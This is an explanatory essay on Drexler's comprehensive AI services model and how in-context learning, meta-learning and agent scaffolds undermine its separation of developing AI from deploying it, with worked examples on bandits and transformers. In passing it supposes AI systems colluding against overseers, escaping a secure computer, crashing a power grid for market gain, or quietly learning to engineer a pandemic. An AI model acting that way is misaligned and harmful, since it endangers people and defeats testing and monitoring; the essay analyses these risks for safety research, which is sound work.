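# How in-context learning and agent scaffolds blur the line between developing and deploying AI

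## How the services model separates building AI from using it

*Reframing Superintelligence* (K. Eric Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, sets out comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model of how advanced AI might be organised. In the model, general intelligence is a pool of AI services that each do a limited job, and one of those jobs is developing new services. Much of the model's appeal for safety comes from separating building AI from using it. A development process makes products, people test and release them, and the products then do their jobs without changing themselves.

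Many AI systems now in use blur the line between building AI and using it. Some learn a new task from the text a user gives them. Some write tools and keep them for later, or rewrite the program they run in. At least one company has retrained a product on its users' choices while those users were still working with it. How far such cases undermine the separation depends on exactly what Drexler claimed.

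Drexler was arguing against a picture of the danger in which the same system improves AI and acts on the world. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, worked out what might follow if the machine were a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that pursued goals in the world and rewrote itself to pursue them better. Drexler replied that AI improves through research and development, which consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks, and that people can automate those tasks piece by piece without combining them in one agent. The improvement is still recursive, because better AI helps to make better AI, but it happens across a whole technology and no single system has to improve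 itself.

### Services, products and development

Drexler defines a service as a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. An AI system could also act in ways that help no client, and he thinks the older language of goals and utility fits that case better.

Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described a translation system as a mathematical function from character string to character string. It takes text in one language, returns text in another, and then does the same with the next text. The translator is the product of a separate development process, which includes everything that went into making it. By the time of the 2019 report, that process already had layers. Some systems searched for good network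 designs, others trained the chosen design on example sentences, and only the trained result went to the public. Google had trained one such design on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a version with 278 million parameters could handle twelve language pairs.

The translation example separates two things that people tend to confuse: how much a system knows and how much it tries to do. A better translator would use knowledge of chemistry to translate chemistry books and knowledge of human motives to translate novels, and Drexler sees no limit to the knowledge that might help. But its task is still to translate the sentence at hand. A system that spent effort planning anything else would be slower and more expensive to run, so developers would tend to weed it out. They don't need to write a formal definition of translation, because the training data, the measure of success and the limits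 on computing power together define the task.

Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation, and a translator is about as clear a case of the separation between building and using AI as one could pick, so the example may not generalize far.

### Four claims

Drexler does not number them, but the separation comes down to four claims.

A product need not contain the machinery that developed it. A translation service does not need an AI laboratory's tools, and the laboratory can use far more data, computing power and time to build a translator than a single translation would justify. A person who gains a skill changes, but a computer system may develop a capability by building another system that has it, without changing itself. This separation matters for safety because it removes the feedback loop at the centre of the older picture: a translator that cannot alter itself cannot make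 itself more capable or edit its own purpose, however much it has learned about the world. The separation also weakens the motive for building a dangerous, self-modifying agent, since such an agent adds little if a pool of services can supply new capabilities on request. Drexler judged the remaining incentives to build one "remarkably small".

An AI system can be intelligent without continuing to learn after its release. Drexler illustrates this with a human expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The expert might still do brilliant work in science, and everyone would still recognise the expert as intelligent. Freezing what a system has learned is standard practice in software, where "each released version of an AI system can be a fixed, stable software object". This includes systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens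 whatever behaviour earns a reward. The rewards shape the system during training but play no part in how the finished system performs.

Fixity makes AI systems safer by making them more predictable. If using a skill always meant learning, every capable system would be changeable, and so potentially unstable. Drexler also argues that fixity makes collusion harder. He wants some AI systems to propose answers and others to criticise them, and the standard worry is that the two groups will collude against the people asking. Fixed functions cannot negotiate with one another or adapt to one another's purposes, and systems that start every problem with no memory of the last one cannot base their choices on what happened before.

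Fixed products are also well suited to testing before release, which Drexler calls perhaps the most important advantage of the separation. Developers can test both the whole system and its parts. For instance, they can test a component that predicts what people would approve of by running it alone in several different settings. The same tests would be hard to interpret if the component were inside a self-modifying agent with goals, because the agent might have reasons to deceive the testers. Developers can then use the parts that pass in new products. But a test remains evidence about a system only if the system hasn't changed since, or if someone knows which changes matter.

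The last claim is that products improve because a central developer pools the experience of many copies, trains on it, tests the upgrade and sends it out. *N* copies gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one copy would need, and each copy's share of the training cost is 1/*N*. Drexler's example is Tesla, which was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. In one hour, that many cars gather as much driving experience as one car would in more than eleven years of nonstop driving. Drexler wrote that a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete in performance or safety.

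Pooling also reduces each car's exposure to new faults. If a new kind of fault appears in one of *N* cars and the developer corrects the cause in all of them before another car meets it, the chance that a given car ever meets the fault is at most 1/*N*. This is a demanding condition. If *k* cars meet the fault before the correction arrives, the chance is *k*/*N*, and pooling gives no protection against a fault that strikes every car on the same day. Pooling does help when faults are rare and scattered. It makes supervision easier in the same way. An owner would find it intolerable if a machine had to ask for human advice in every new situation, but if the answer given to one machine serves all the others, each owner hardly notices the requests.

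Pooling also matters to the model because it gives developers a commercial motive to keep development in one place. The claims that products can do without a development apparatus, stay fixed and be tested first are only about what is possible, and developers might still choose to do something else. Drexler therefore offers the services model both as a description of what developers already do and as a prescription for what they should keep doing. He considers it fortunate that the two agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit the direction the field is already taking.

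The motive is only as strong as the advantage of pooled learning over local learning, and Drexler's argument for that advantage assumes that agents perform similar tasks. Roads are much alike for every car, but work habits differ between offices and software differs between companies. A product that has to fit one office or company gains less from the experience of a million copies elsewhere, so developers may well have more incentive to make it learn locally.

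### Why research could run fast

The separation also supports an argument about speed. A common worry was that competition would push people out of AI research because they are slow, and that safety would suffer as a result. Drexler answers by dividing the research into basic technology and applications. Basic technology means algorithms, network designs, training methods and research tools. These feed back into research, since a better training method helps researchers find the next one, and this inner loop sets the pace of progress. Applications are systems for tasks such as driving cars or planning medical studies. Developers build them outside the loop, using the technology it has produced.

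A new training method doesn't affect the public until someone uses it to build an application. Drexler therefore concludes that the inner loop can run fast with relatively little human guidance, while people closely oversee the applications, which do affect the world. He adds that strong guidance doesn't burden application development, because learning what people want is already part of making a product they will want to use.

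Drexler also distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. Participation means doing some of the work inside the loop, which can cause delay. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching things like information flow, resource use and the abilities of the resulting components, so that people can step in if something looks wrong. Guidance and monitoring can happen from outside the loop, so a laboratory could drop human participation and keep the other two. Drexler sets aside the questions of what monitors should look for and how they should respond. He also sets aside application development, noting only that it raises different concerns and that many applications will need extensive human involvement.

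This argument depends on products staying outside the research loop, but Drexler says only that research loops "need not" be directly linked to applications. If a laboratory uses a released product in its own research, the two are linked, and the product's faults can enter the process that makes its successor. The argument is also less reassuring about basic components than it may seem. A flaw in a training method does no harm inside the laboratory, but it carries over into every application built with the method, and fast research leaves less time to notice it. Drexler intends monitors to catch such flaws.

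### What Drexler allowed for

Drexler expected the range of services to include "adaptive, upgradable, task-oriented agents". In the 2018 talk he granted that "agent" has no sharp definition and said he would use the word for a system best thought of as directed toward goals, planning and interacting with the world. Self-driving cars qualify, as do many other things people want. He asked that such agents have bounded tasks. He accepted adaptation within a task but objected to open-ended self-transformation.

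Development continues after release. Drexler lists its stages as defining a function, designing and building the system, testing it, deploying it, gathering feedback from use and upgrading, and he describes them as looped and overlapping. Building and use remain separate as long as the feedback goes to the developer, who turns it into a new version and tests that version before anyone relies on it. But if the new code automatically replaces the old, Drexler concedes that it may be natural to speak of self-modification. He replies that central development will give better results in many practical cases.

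Two of Drexler's own examples don't fit this separation neatly. One is XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose training objectives included supportive emotional relationships with people and long conversations. Drexler remarked that it did this very well and was continuing to learn, and he used it to illustrate the special risks of human-like learning. The other is a sketch of an AI service for engineering design, which generates candidate designs, simulates and scores them, and adds new ones to a shared library for later work to build on. Because the library grows while the service is in use, the service can do more over time without being retrained.

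Elsewhere, Drexler says plainly that people could easily undo the separation. Learning and action "can of course be fused in a single system", though he thinks learning often works better when kept apart. The levels of developer, training system and trained agent can also merge. He describes an unpleasantly realistic case in which a reinforcement-learning system has read and write access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might find that crashing a power grid helps a bet against the market. He also sees no sharp line between safe AI services and unsafe AGI agents. The separation in the 2019 report is therefore a pattern that developers have reasons to follow, but the technology does not enforce it. The safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo soon raised objections, and Drexler revised his account in 2023.

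### Weights, context and scaffold

Drexler was writing before products built on large language models came into general use, and three terms for their parts have since become standard.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. The weights are the numbers in this calculation that a program adjusts during training. The program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Almost all of the 278 million adjustable numbers in Google's translator were weights, and large language models have many billions of them. After training, the developer can freeze the weights and give every user the same set.

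A language model is a network that continues a text. Its context is all the text it receives on a given run, which may include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, documents, worked examples, and whatever the model has already written in reply. None of this text changes the model's weights, which are frozen. The next conversation starts with the same weights and without the earlier text, unless another program has saved part of that text and adds it to the new context.

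That other program belongs to the scaffold, the software around the model. A simple scaffold only passes a user's sentence in and the answer out. A more elaborate one assembles the context, calls the model, and checks whether the output contains a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a program to run. The model only produces text, so the scaffold runs any requested tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating until the task is finished or the budget runs out. People now usually use "AI agent" to mean a model in this kind of scaffold that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a task.

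### Four places where a change can be stored

With these parts in hand, one can write the behaviour of a product as a function of four things:

behaviour = *f*(*C*, *M*, *S*, *W*)

Here *C* is the context, *M* the stored notes and tools that outlast a single run, *S* the scaffold and *W* the weights. This report uses the division to sort the cases that follow, though the division is neither Drexler's nor standard. For a plain translator, *M* is empty, *S* and *W* are fixed, and *C* is only the text to translate. Apart from any deliberate randomness in word choice, the output therefore depends only on the input, as in Drexler's function from string to string.

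Suppose a manufacturer wants the German word *Akku* translated as "battery pack" and never as "battery". There are four places to put the correction.

| Place | How the correction gets in | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A user types the rule above the text | Until the conversation ends | That user |
| Stored notes and tools | The product saves the rule in a glossary and loads it on later runs | Until someone or something deletes the entry | Everyone who shares the glossary |
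| Scaffold | A new step in the program checks each translation for the word and sends mistakes back | Until the next edit of the program | Everyone who uses that copy of the program |
| Weights | Further training on corrected translations | Until later training weakens or reverses it | Everyone who uses those weights |

How easily a person can see a change depends on where it was made. Anyone can read a glossary entry, and a programmer can read the extra step, but nobody can read a change spread over billions of weights. A change to the weights may also alter translations that have nothing to do with batteries.

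The boundaries are not exact. Stored notes affect the model only once the scaffold has copied them into the context, and a tool that an agent writes is code, just as the scaffold is. A useful way to distinguish tools from the scaffold is by what they control. A tool runs only when the agent calls it, whereas the scaffold controls what the model sees, which tools exist and when the work stops.

Drexler's fixed software object corresponds most clearly to a fixed scaffold and fixed weights. He treated stored memory as something for designers to control. Because digital systems keep their memory physically distinct, a designer can separate the performance of one task from cumulative learning. One of the constraints Drexler lists is restarting a system from a saved checkpoint so that it does not retain what it has learned. He treated the context simply as input.

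This difference affects how much testers can learn before release. They run *f* at particular values of *C* and *M* and infer how it behaves at the others. With a translator, the untried values of *C* are other sentences, and testers can infer a lot about those from a good sample. With a product that accepts instructions, reads files and keeps notes, the untried values include whatever its users or the product itself will write there after release, and testers have no comparable sample.

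## The early objection that a service could learn while it runs

Drexler's case for the services model relies on the claim that a system can be competent without continuing to learn. In January 2019, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo both objected to how Drexler used this claim, Shah in a summary of Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong and Ngo in a blog post he wrote before reading Shah's summary.

Shah accepted that learning and competence can be separated, even in systems trained by reinforcement learning. But he thought this did not address the case people were worried about, in which a system learns or plans at "test time", meaning while it is running after training.

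He mentioned several ways this could happen. In online learning, training continues while the system runs, so its weights keep changing. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, training produces a system with its own learning method, which it can use even after the developer has frozen the weights. A system trained in the ordinary way might also write to an external memory and use it to carry out a planning process separate from the training procedure.

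Of these, only online learning necessarily breaks Drexler's rule that a released product can be a fixed software object. With meta-learning or an external memory, a developer can freeze the weights and confirm that they haven't changed, and the product can still gain new abilities during a job.

In the comments under Shah's post, Donald Hobson doubted that training would remove harmful plans such as breaking out of a secure computer. Shah answered that, on the view of AI he found most favourable to Drexler, competence requires experience. A system would have to try to break out a few times before it became good at it, and because the early attempts would fail and get no reward, training would discourage the behaviour. Hobson replied that a system that got stuck so easily would not be very intelligent, since people can often tell that a good plan must exist, find it and carry it out successfully.

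Two years later, Shah largely agreed with Hobson. He still thought a system must learn about a subject before it can act competently in it, but he no longer expected people to notice the learning. A system with a plan to engineer a pandemic would read genetics textbooks until it was confident the plan would succeed, rather than learn by trying and failing. If that is right, test-time learning removes the failed attempts that training could have corrected and that might have alerted the developer.

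Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues from efficiency instead. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services also need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to put those faculties in one system than to rebuild them for every service. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks as fast as people do, because nobody would need to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service but the sort of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about, and he concluded that meta-learning "doesn't fit naturally into CAIS".

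Ngo used writing his own post as an example of a task that is hard to split up. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through conversations and reading, that kept changing as he wrote. He didn't see how a developer could divide this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.

If Shah is right, a product can meet Drexler's definition of "fixed" and still learn. Ngo's argument, if correct, gives developers a reason to prefer such products, so Drexler can no longer count on commercial incentives to confine learning to the laboratory. The last step of Ngo's argument is the weakest, because a system can learn very quickly without being anything like an AGI.

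### A frozen network that learns a slot machine

Researchers had already built networks that learn with frozen weights. The best-known early examples are in two 2016 papers, *RL²* by Duan and colleagues and *Learning to reinforcement learn* by Wang and colleagues. Drexler cites both in a list of what reinforcement learning can produce besides agents, in this case another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

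The method needs a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, its internal state, from one step to the next. At each step the network computes a new state from the old state and the latest input:

*h*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁; *W*)

Here *h* is the internal state, *a* the action the network took on the previous step, *r* the reward that followed, and *W* the weights. The network chooses its next action based on *h*ₜ. The weights determine how the state changes, but the state can change at every step while the weights stay the same.

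A standard problem for such a network is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. The player has to find out which lever is better while playing. In a simple version, one lever pays a coin 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and on each new machine either lever is equally likely to be the better one.

During training, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm runs the network on many machines. It resets the network's internal state before each new machine but not between pulls, and it adjusts the weights to increase the total winnings per machine. Left is the better lever on only half the machines, so to score well the weights have to encode a procedure for tracking what each lever has paid and favouring the one that looks better, rather than a fixed answer such as "pull left".

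The developer then freezes the weights and gives the network a machine that was not in its training. The table shows four pulls by an ideal player. A well-trained network should behave much like this player, though its internal state need not contain the odds in readable form.

| Pull | Lever | Result | Odds that left is the better lever | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
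| 1 | Left | Coin | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | Left | Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | Right | Nothing | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 4 | Left | Coin | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

A coin from the left lever is nine times as likely if left is the better lever (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds that left is better by nine. Getting nothing from the left lever divides those odds by nine. The effects are reversed for the right lever. The player therefore needs to remember only one number, the count of results that favoured left minus the count that favoured right.

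Averaged over many machines, this player wins 50% of the time on the first pull, 82% on the second and about 88% on the fourth, and the rate approaches 90% as play continues. Wiping the player's memory after every pull would keep the rate at 50%, so the improvement comes entirely from the changing state.

A slow learning process in the laboratory sets the weights, while a fast one during use changes only the internal state, which disappears when the next machine arrives. Drexler's separation between development and use applies only to the slow process.

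The example also conflicts with Drexler's claim that rewards play no part in how a finished system performs. The finished bandit player receives the reward as an input after every pull and needs it to do its job.

None of this makes the bandit player dangerous. It can learn only which lever is better, because it receives no other information. Testers can also estimate its future winnings well by running it on thousands of machines, provided the future machines are of the same kind. If they are not, the estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the two levers swap payout rates after 100 pulls. A player that follows the procedure in the table will have so much evidence for the lever that used to be better that it keeps pulling it roughly another 100 times. Its weights and procedure are the same ones that passed the test, but what it learned about the levers is no longer true.

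So whether test-time learning undermines a test depends on how far the problems in use resemble the problems in the test.

### Drexler's replies

After the summary appeared, Drexler and Shah exchanged emails, and Shah posted some of them with Drexler's permission. Drexler wrote that many people in the field had come to see flexible optimization itself as the problem, when it typically constrains strongly what a system does. He directly answered the worry about planning at test time by calling flexible computation in pursuit of a bounded task "simply useful", however far ahead the system plans and however much it needs to know.

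Drexler's 2019 report supports this answer by arguing that making a machine very good at one job takes away its capacity for others. A race car, for example, cannot carry a load of passengers. Drexler expected the same of AI systems when their objectives have limits in space, time and scope and when using resources counts against them. Such a system loses more than it gains by planning for anything outside its task. Developers can strengthen the effect by penalizing computation during training, and the penalty need not match the real price of computing.

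Drexler's argument fits the bandit player well. Training on slot machines produces a network that learns about slot machines, and any capacity it used for something else would be wasted. The argument is much weaker for the kind of system Ngo described, whose task is to learn whatever task comes next. Optimization still makes such a system good at its task, but that task includes learning about subjects the developer didn't choose, so training will favour a general ability to learn.

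Shah thought it reasonable to predict that systems specialised for bounded tasks would not run broad searches for long-term plans. But he still worried about "inner optimizers", search processes that arise inside a network during training and may optimize for something other than what training rewarded. He said he didn't know what Drexler thought about them.

A system that makes plans for other people to carry out is a difficult case even if the system itself doesn't learn. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what would stop a bounded service from responding to a request for a plan to cure cancer with one that caused human extinction. Shah answered that the harmful steps would then be part of the plan, not aims of the service, and that this seemed easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. Peter McCluskey suggested that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give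 to software and would want people to break it into narrower tasks. That is probably a fair reading of Drexler, but it makes safety depend on the people who choose the tasks, and if a service accepts any request, those people are its users.

Drexler's other main reply is that developing a system centrally from pooled data usually works better than having it modify itself. This is a good reply to the objection about online learning, because if a million copies each adjusted their own weights, the developer would have a million different products to test.

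It doesn't answer the case for meta-learning, because a meta-learned system doesn't modify its own weights and is itself a product of central development, so the two don't compete. A network can learn how to play from the pooled experience of a million slot machines, but it can't learn from that experience which lever is better on the machine in front of it, because left and right are equally good on average. A product has to learn that kind of fact while it runs or do without it. Drexler seems to have accepted this, since in the caption to his own diagram of pooled learning, agents "independently plan, act, and adapt" while the developer collects the results.

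Drexler gives a better reply in a less prominent part of the report. He suggests that if research into open-ended learning produced opaque and troublesome agents, developers could use them to make compact systems that keep a general ability to learn but lack the information, skills and goals of a dangerous AGI. Here he allows a product to learn in use and seeks safety by limiting what it can learn from. A system cannot perform a task that requires information it doesn't have. For example, he says nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

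Such limits are easy to set for the bandit player, which receives only two facts per pull. They also answer Ngo's last step, since a fast learner with narrow inputs is still a service. But this reply works only while the inputs stay narrow, and a product that reads its users' documents or searches the web can learn about almost anything people have written down. Drexler's position then depends less on whether a product learns than on what its developer lets it see and keep.

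### Foundation models and the 2023 reassessment

Shah also disagreed with the report about whether a collection of separate services could keep up with a single integrated system. He expected services to come first, but he thought integrated systems would gradually replace them on any particular task once there was enough computing power, data and model capacity.

The researcher Matthew Barnett returned to this subject in 2023, after foundation models had become the usual way to build AI. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Barnett had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. He thought that approach had become far too wasteful, because it was much cheaper to train one general model and fine-tune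 it for each task. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on a small amount of specific data.

Barnett illustrated the difference with invented figures. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. After a long wait, many tasks would then be automated quickly. Only a few firms could afford to build the general model, and a fault in it might carry over to other firms' products built on it. Barnett thought this concentration might also make AI safer, because a few firms are easier to control, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

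Barnett's account supports Ngo's point about shared faculties, since developers did find it efficient to build them once. It gives less support to his point about retraining, because fine-tuning is still training, and a developer can do it before release and test the result. Barnett also expected many products to remain specialised, because a general model costs more to run than a smaller one compressed for a single job. He concluded that the services model needed an update but that its core might well be right.

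Drexler reached a similar verdict the same year, when he reviewed his report section by section. He admitted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and now a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. But he thought the report's abstract model still fitted, because people were using general models in focused roles, and their generality made them easier to specialise.

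He conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued that a unified general agent would be harder to build than a set of services and would offer little in return. In 2023 he still saw little value in one, but he acknowledged that language models had significantly weakened his argument about difficulty, and he thought people would probably build such agents. He also expected the services that deal directly with people to come to work like a general agent, though with an internal structure that people could monitor and correct more easily.

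On learning, Drexler thought that language models had strengthened his distinction because they acquire a great deal of knowledge from text without taking any action in the world. They do show that a system can learn without acting, but Shah's objection was about whether a system can learn while it acts, and the reassessment doesn't address that.

In a passage about preventing AI systems from colluding, Drexler wrote that persistent memory and communication between models were strictly optional. A developer can build an adviser with no memory of earlier conversations. But a customer who has to explain the same preferences every morning will want one that remembers, and nothing in the services model gives the developer a commercial reason to refuse.

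Drexler lists several ways people fit a general model to a role, including further training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts. The first three change the weights, and a developer can finish them before release. But prompts often come from the user after the developer has finished testing.

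## In-context learning: a fixed model that acquires a task from its prompt

Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that a prompt could partly replace this fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and then tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its weights. GPT-3's only information about each task came from its training and the text in its context.

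The tests of GPT-3 had three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and no examples, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt included as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,400 English words. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Few-shot |
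|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random punctuation from between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word with rotated letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Spell a reversed word forwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Answer general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

In the punctuation puzzle, for instance, GPT-3 had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". It rarely managed this from the instruction alone, but after 100 examples it succeeded two times out of three. The same number of examples didn't help it restore reversed words. In the general-knowledge test the gain was small, probably because examples can show the form of an answer but can't supply the fact needed to answer the next question.

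Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of the model, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with size and few-shot scores rose faster, so larger models benefited more from the same examples. The researchers called this in-context learning and described it as a form of meta-learning, in which training is the slow process and reading the prompt is the fast one, as in the networks that learned to play slot machines. But the developers of those networks had trained them to learn, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token of ordinary text.

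GPT-3 offered the saving Ngo had predicted in 2019, because nobody had to retrain it for each task. It still did worse than fine-tuned models on many benchmarks, and little better than chance on some tasks that involve comparing two sentences.

### How frozen weights can learn

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer relies on attention layers, which process each token by comparing it with the others in the context, giving each of those a score, and adding up information from them in proportion to the scores. The frozen weights determine how the layer compares tokens and what information it passes on, but the scores also depend on the text, so a new prompt leads to a different calculation.

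Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tested whether this is enough for learning. They trained a small, 9.5-million-weight transformer on arithmetic alone. Each prompt had its own hidden rule, which multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own coefficient and added the results. The prompt showed several sets of inputs with their answers, and the model had to predict the answer for the next set. Training covered 32 million rules.

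The researchers then tested the trained model on new rules. Each rule had 20 unknown coefficients, so least squares, the textbook method, gives exact answers once it has 20 examples. The transformer's average error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Similar training produced transformers that could learn small neural networks and decision trees from examples in the prompt.

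A transformer could do this in several ways. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out one of them, and it is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the hidden rule has a single coefficient, *y* = *wx*, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). An ordinary training program would begin with a guess, say *w* = 0, and improve it by gradient descent, which moves *w* in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences and the learning rate is 0.2, one step gives

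*w* = 0 + 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

The program now answers 2 × 3 = 6 when the input is 3.

An attention layer can get the same answer without computing *w* at all. It compares the new input, 3, with each example input by multiplying them, which gives scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then multiplies each example's answer by its score, adds the results and scales the total by 0.2, a number fixed by its weights:

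0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6

The two calculations give the same sum and differ only in when they multiply by 3. If the user changes the examples to (1, 3) and (2, 6), the layer computes 0.2 × (3 × 3 + 6 × 6) = 9, the right answer for the rule *y* = 3*x*. The layer now triples instead of doubling, with its weights unchanged.

The example uses linear attention, which skips the step in standard attention that converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on any problem of this kind, with any number of inputs. To check whether training leads to such a layer, they trained a layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each and compared its weights with the ones they had worked out on paper. After a simple rescaling, the two sets nearly matched, and a layer with the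 average of the two performed just as well.

The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. A rate of 0.2 is ideal for the example because the squares of the inputs, 1 and 4, add up to 5. If the user illustrates the doubling rule with (2, 4) and (3, 6) instead, one step gives *w* = 5.2, and the layer outputs 15.6 rather than 6 for an input of 3. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they gave their trained layer inputs from a wider range than in training, so, as with the slot machines, good results on one kind of problem don't guarantee good results on another.

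These results come from small models and simple problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected them to explain only part of what happens in large models. In their own experiments, networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and behaved more like an improved variant of it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the gradient-descent account and argues that transformers instead implement a second-order method, which also accounts for how the slope of the error changes. This disagreement matters less for Drexler's separation than for the theory of transformers, because on both accounts the developer supplies a learning procedure and the user supplies what it learns from.

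### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that a prompt has the same effect on a model's output as a particular change to its weights.

The argument concerns an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, *W*. Let *A*(*x*) be what the attention layer passes on for a token *x* when there is no other context, and *A*(*C*, *x*) what it passes on when the context *C* is present. The next layer turns these into *W A*(*x*) and *W A*(*C*, *x*). To get the effect of the context without the context, one needs a change Δ*W* that satisfies

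(*W* + Δ*W*) *A*(*x*) = *W A*(*C*, *x*)

Many changes would do. The smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

Δ*W* = *W* [*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)] *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

The raised T means that a column of numbers is written as a row, and ‖*A*(*x*)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *A*(*x*). To use single numbers in place of columns and tables, suppose *W* = 4, *A*(*x*) = 2 and *A*(*C*, *x*) = 3. The layer outputs 4 × 2 = 8 without the context and 4 × 3 = 12 with it. The formula gives Δ*W* = 4 × (3 − 2) × 2 / 4 = 2, so the new weight is 4 + 2 = 6. Multiplying it by the old input of 2 also gives 12.

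In the general case Δ*W* is one column multiplied by one row, or a rank-one matrix. This is a very limited change, and it does not affect the layer's response to any input at right angles to *A*(*x*). *A*(*x*) only has to be nonzero. Transformers usually have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and these require a second correction, a column of numbers. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on problems like Garg's. Its outputs with the context differed from those with the altered weights by about a millionth.

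The computer that runs the model never calculates Δ*W*. This change also differs for each token *x*, so in general no single edit to the weights exactly reproduces the effect of a context. The formula holds even for a network with random weights and a prompt that contains no task, so the equivalence alone can't show that a model has learned anything.

Dherin and colleagues also showed that the changes from successive tokens can be expressed as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra, since any series of changes can be. Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence of learning. They gave a transformer examples in its context and separately fine-tuned a copy on the same examples. The error fell similarly in both cases, and the weight changes implied by the context pointed in much the same direction as those made by fine-tuning.

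For any given token, a prompt can have the same effect as changing the model's weights, even in a product whose stored weights haven't changed since testing.

### Prompts as a way of selecting known tasks

On a less troubling account, the model learns nothing new from the prompt, which only indicates which of its existing abilities to use. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalised this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. A biography, for example, often gives a person's name and then a nationality. When a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish" because, on this account, the examples help it recognise a pattern from its training.

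Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. If there is a finite list of concepts, the model's prediction is an average over them:

*P*(output | prompt) = Σ *P*(output | concept, prompt) × *P*(concept | prompt)

Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the sentences are about people's occupations and gives nationality a 1% chance, and each example is 20 times as likely if the subject is nationality as if it is occupation. The probability of nationality rises to about 80% after two examples and about 99% after three. The prediction then depends almost entirely on nationality, so the prompt has in effect selected that concept.

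In Bayesian inference, a concept that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the concept behind the prompt is already among those in the training data, so it explains how a model could select a learned concept but doesn't show that models can do nothing else. The account also depends on the rules of Bayesian inference, which language models may not follow. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that they break one of these rules, the martingale property, under which a forecaster should never expect its later forecasts to be higher or lower on average than its present one. The forecasts of language models apparently do drift.

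Whether prompts teach a model new tasks or only select abilities it already has matters a great deal for Drexler's services model. If prompts only select, development is finished at release, because every ability a user will call on was already in the model when testers had it, although they may not have known to look for it. If prompts can teach, the user completes the development, and testers can at most examine beforehand how well the model learns and from what.

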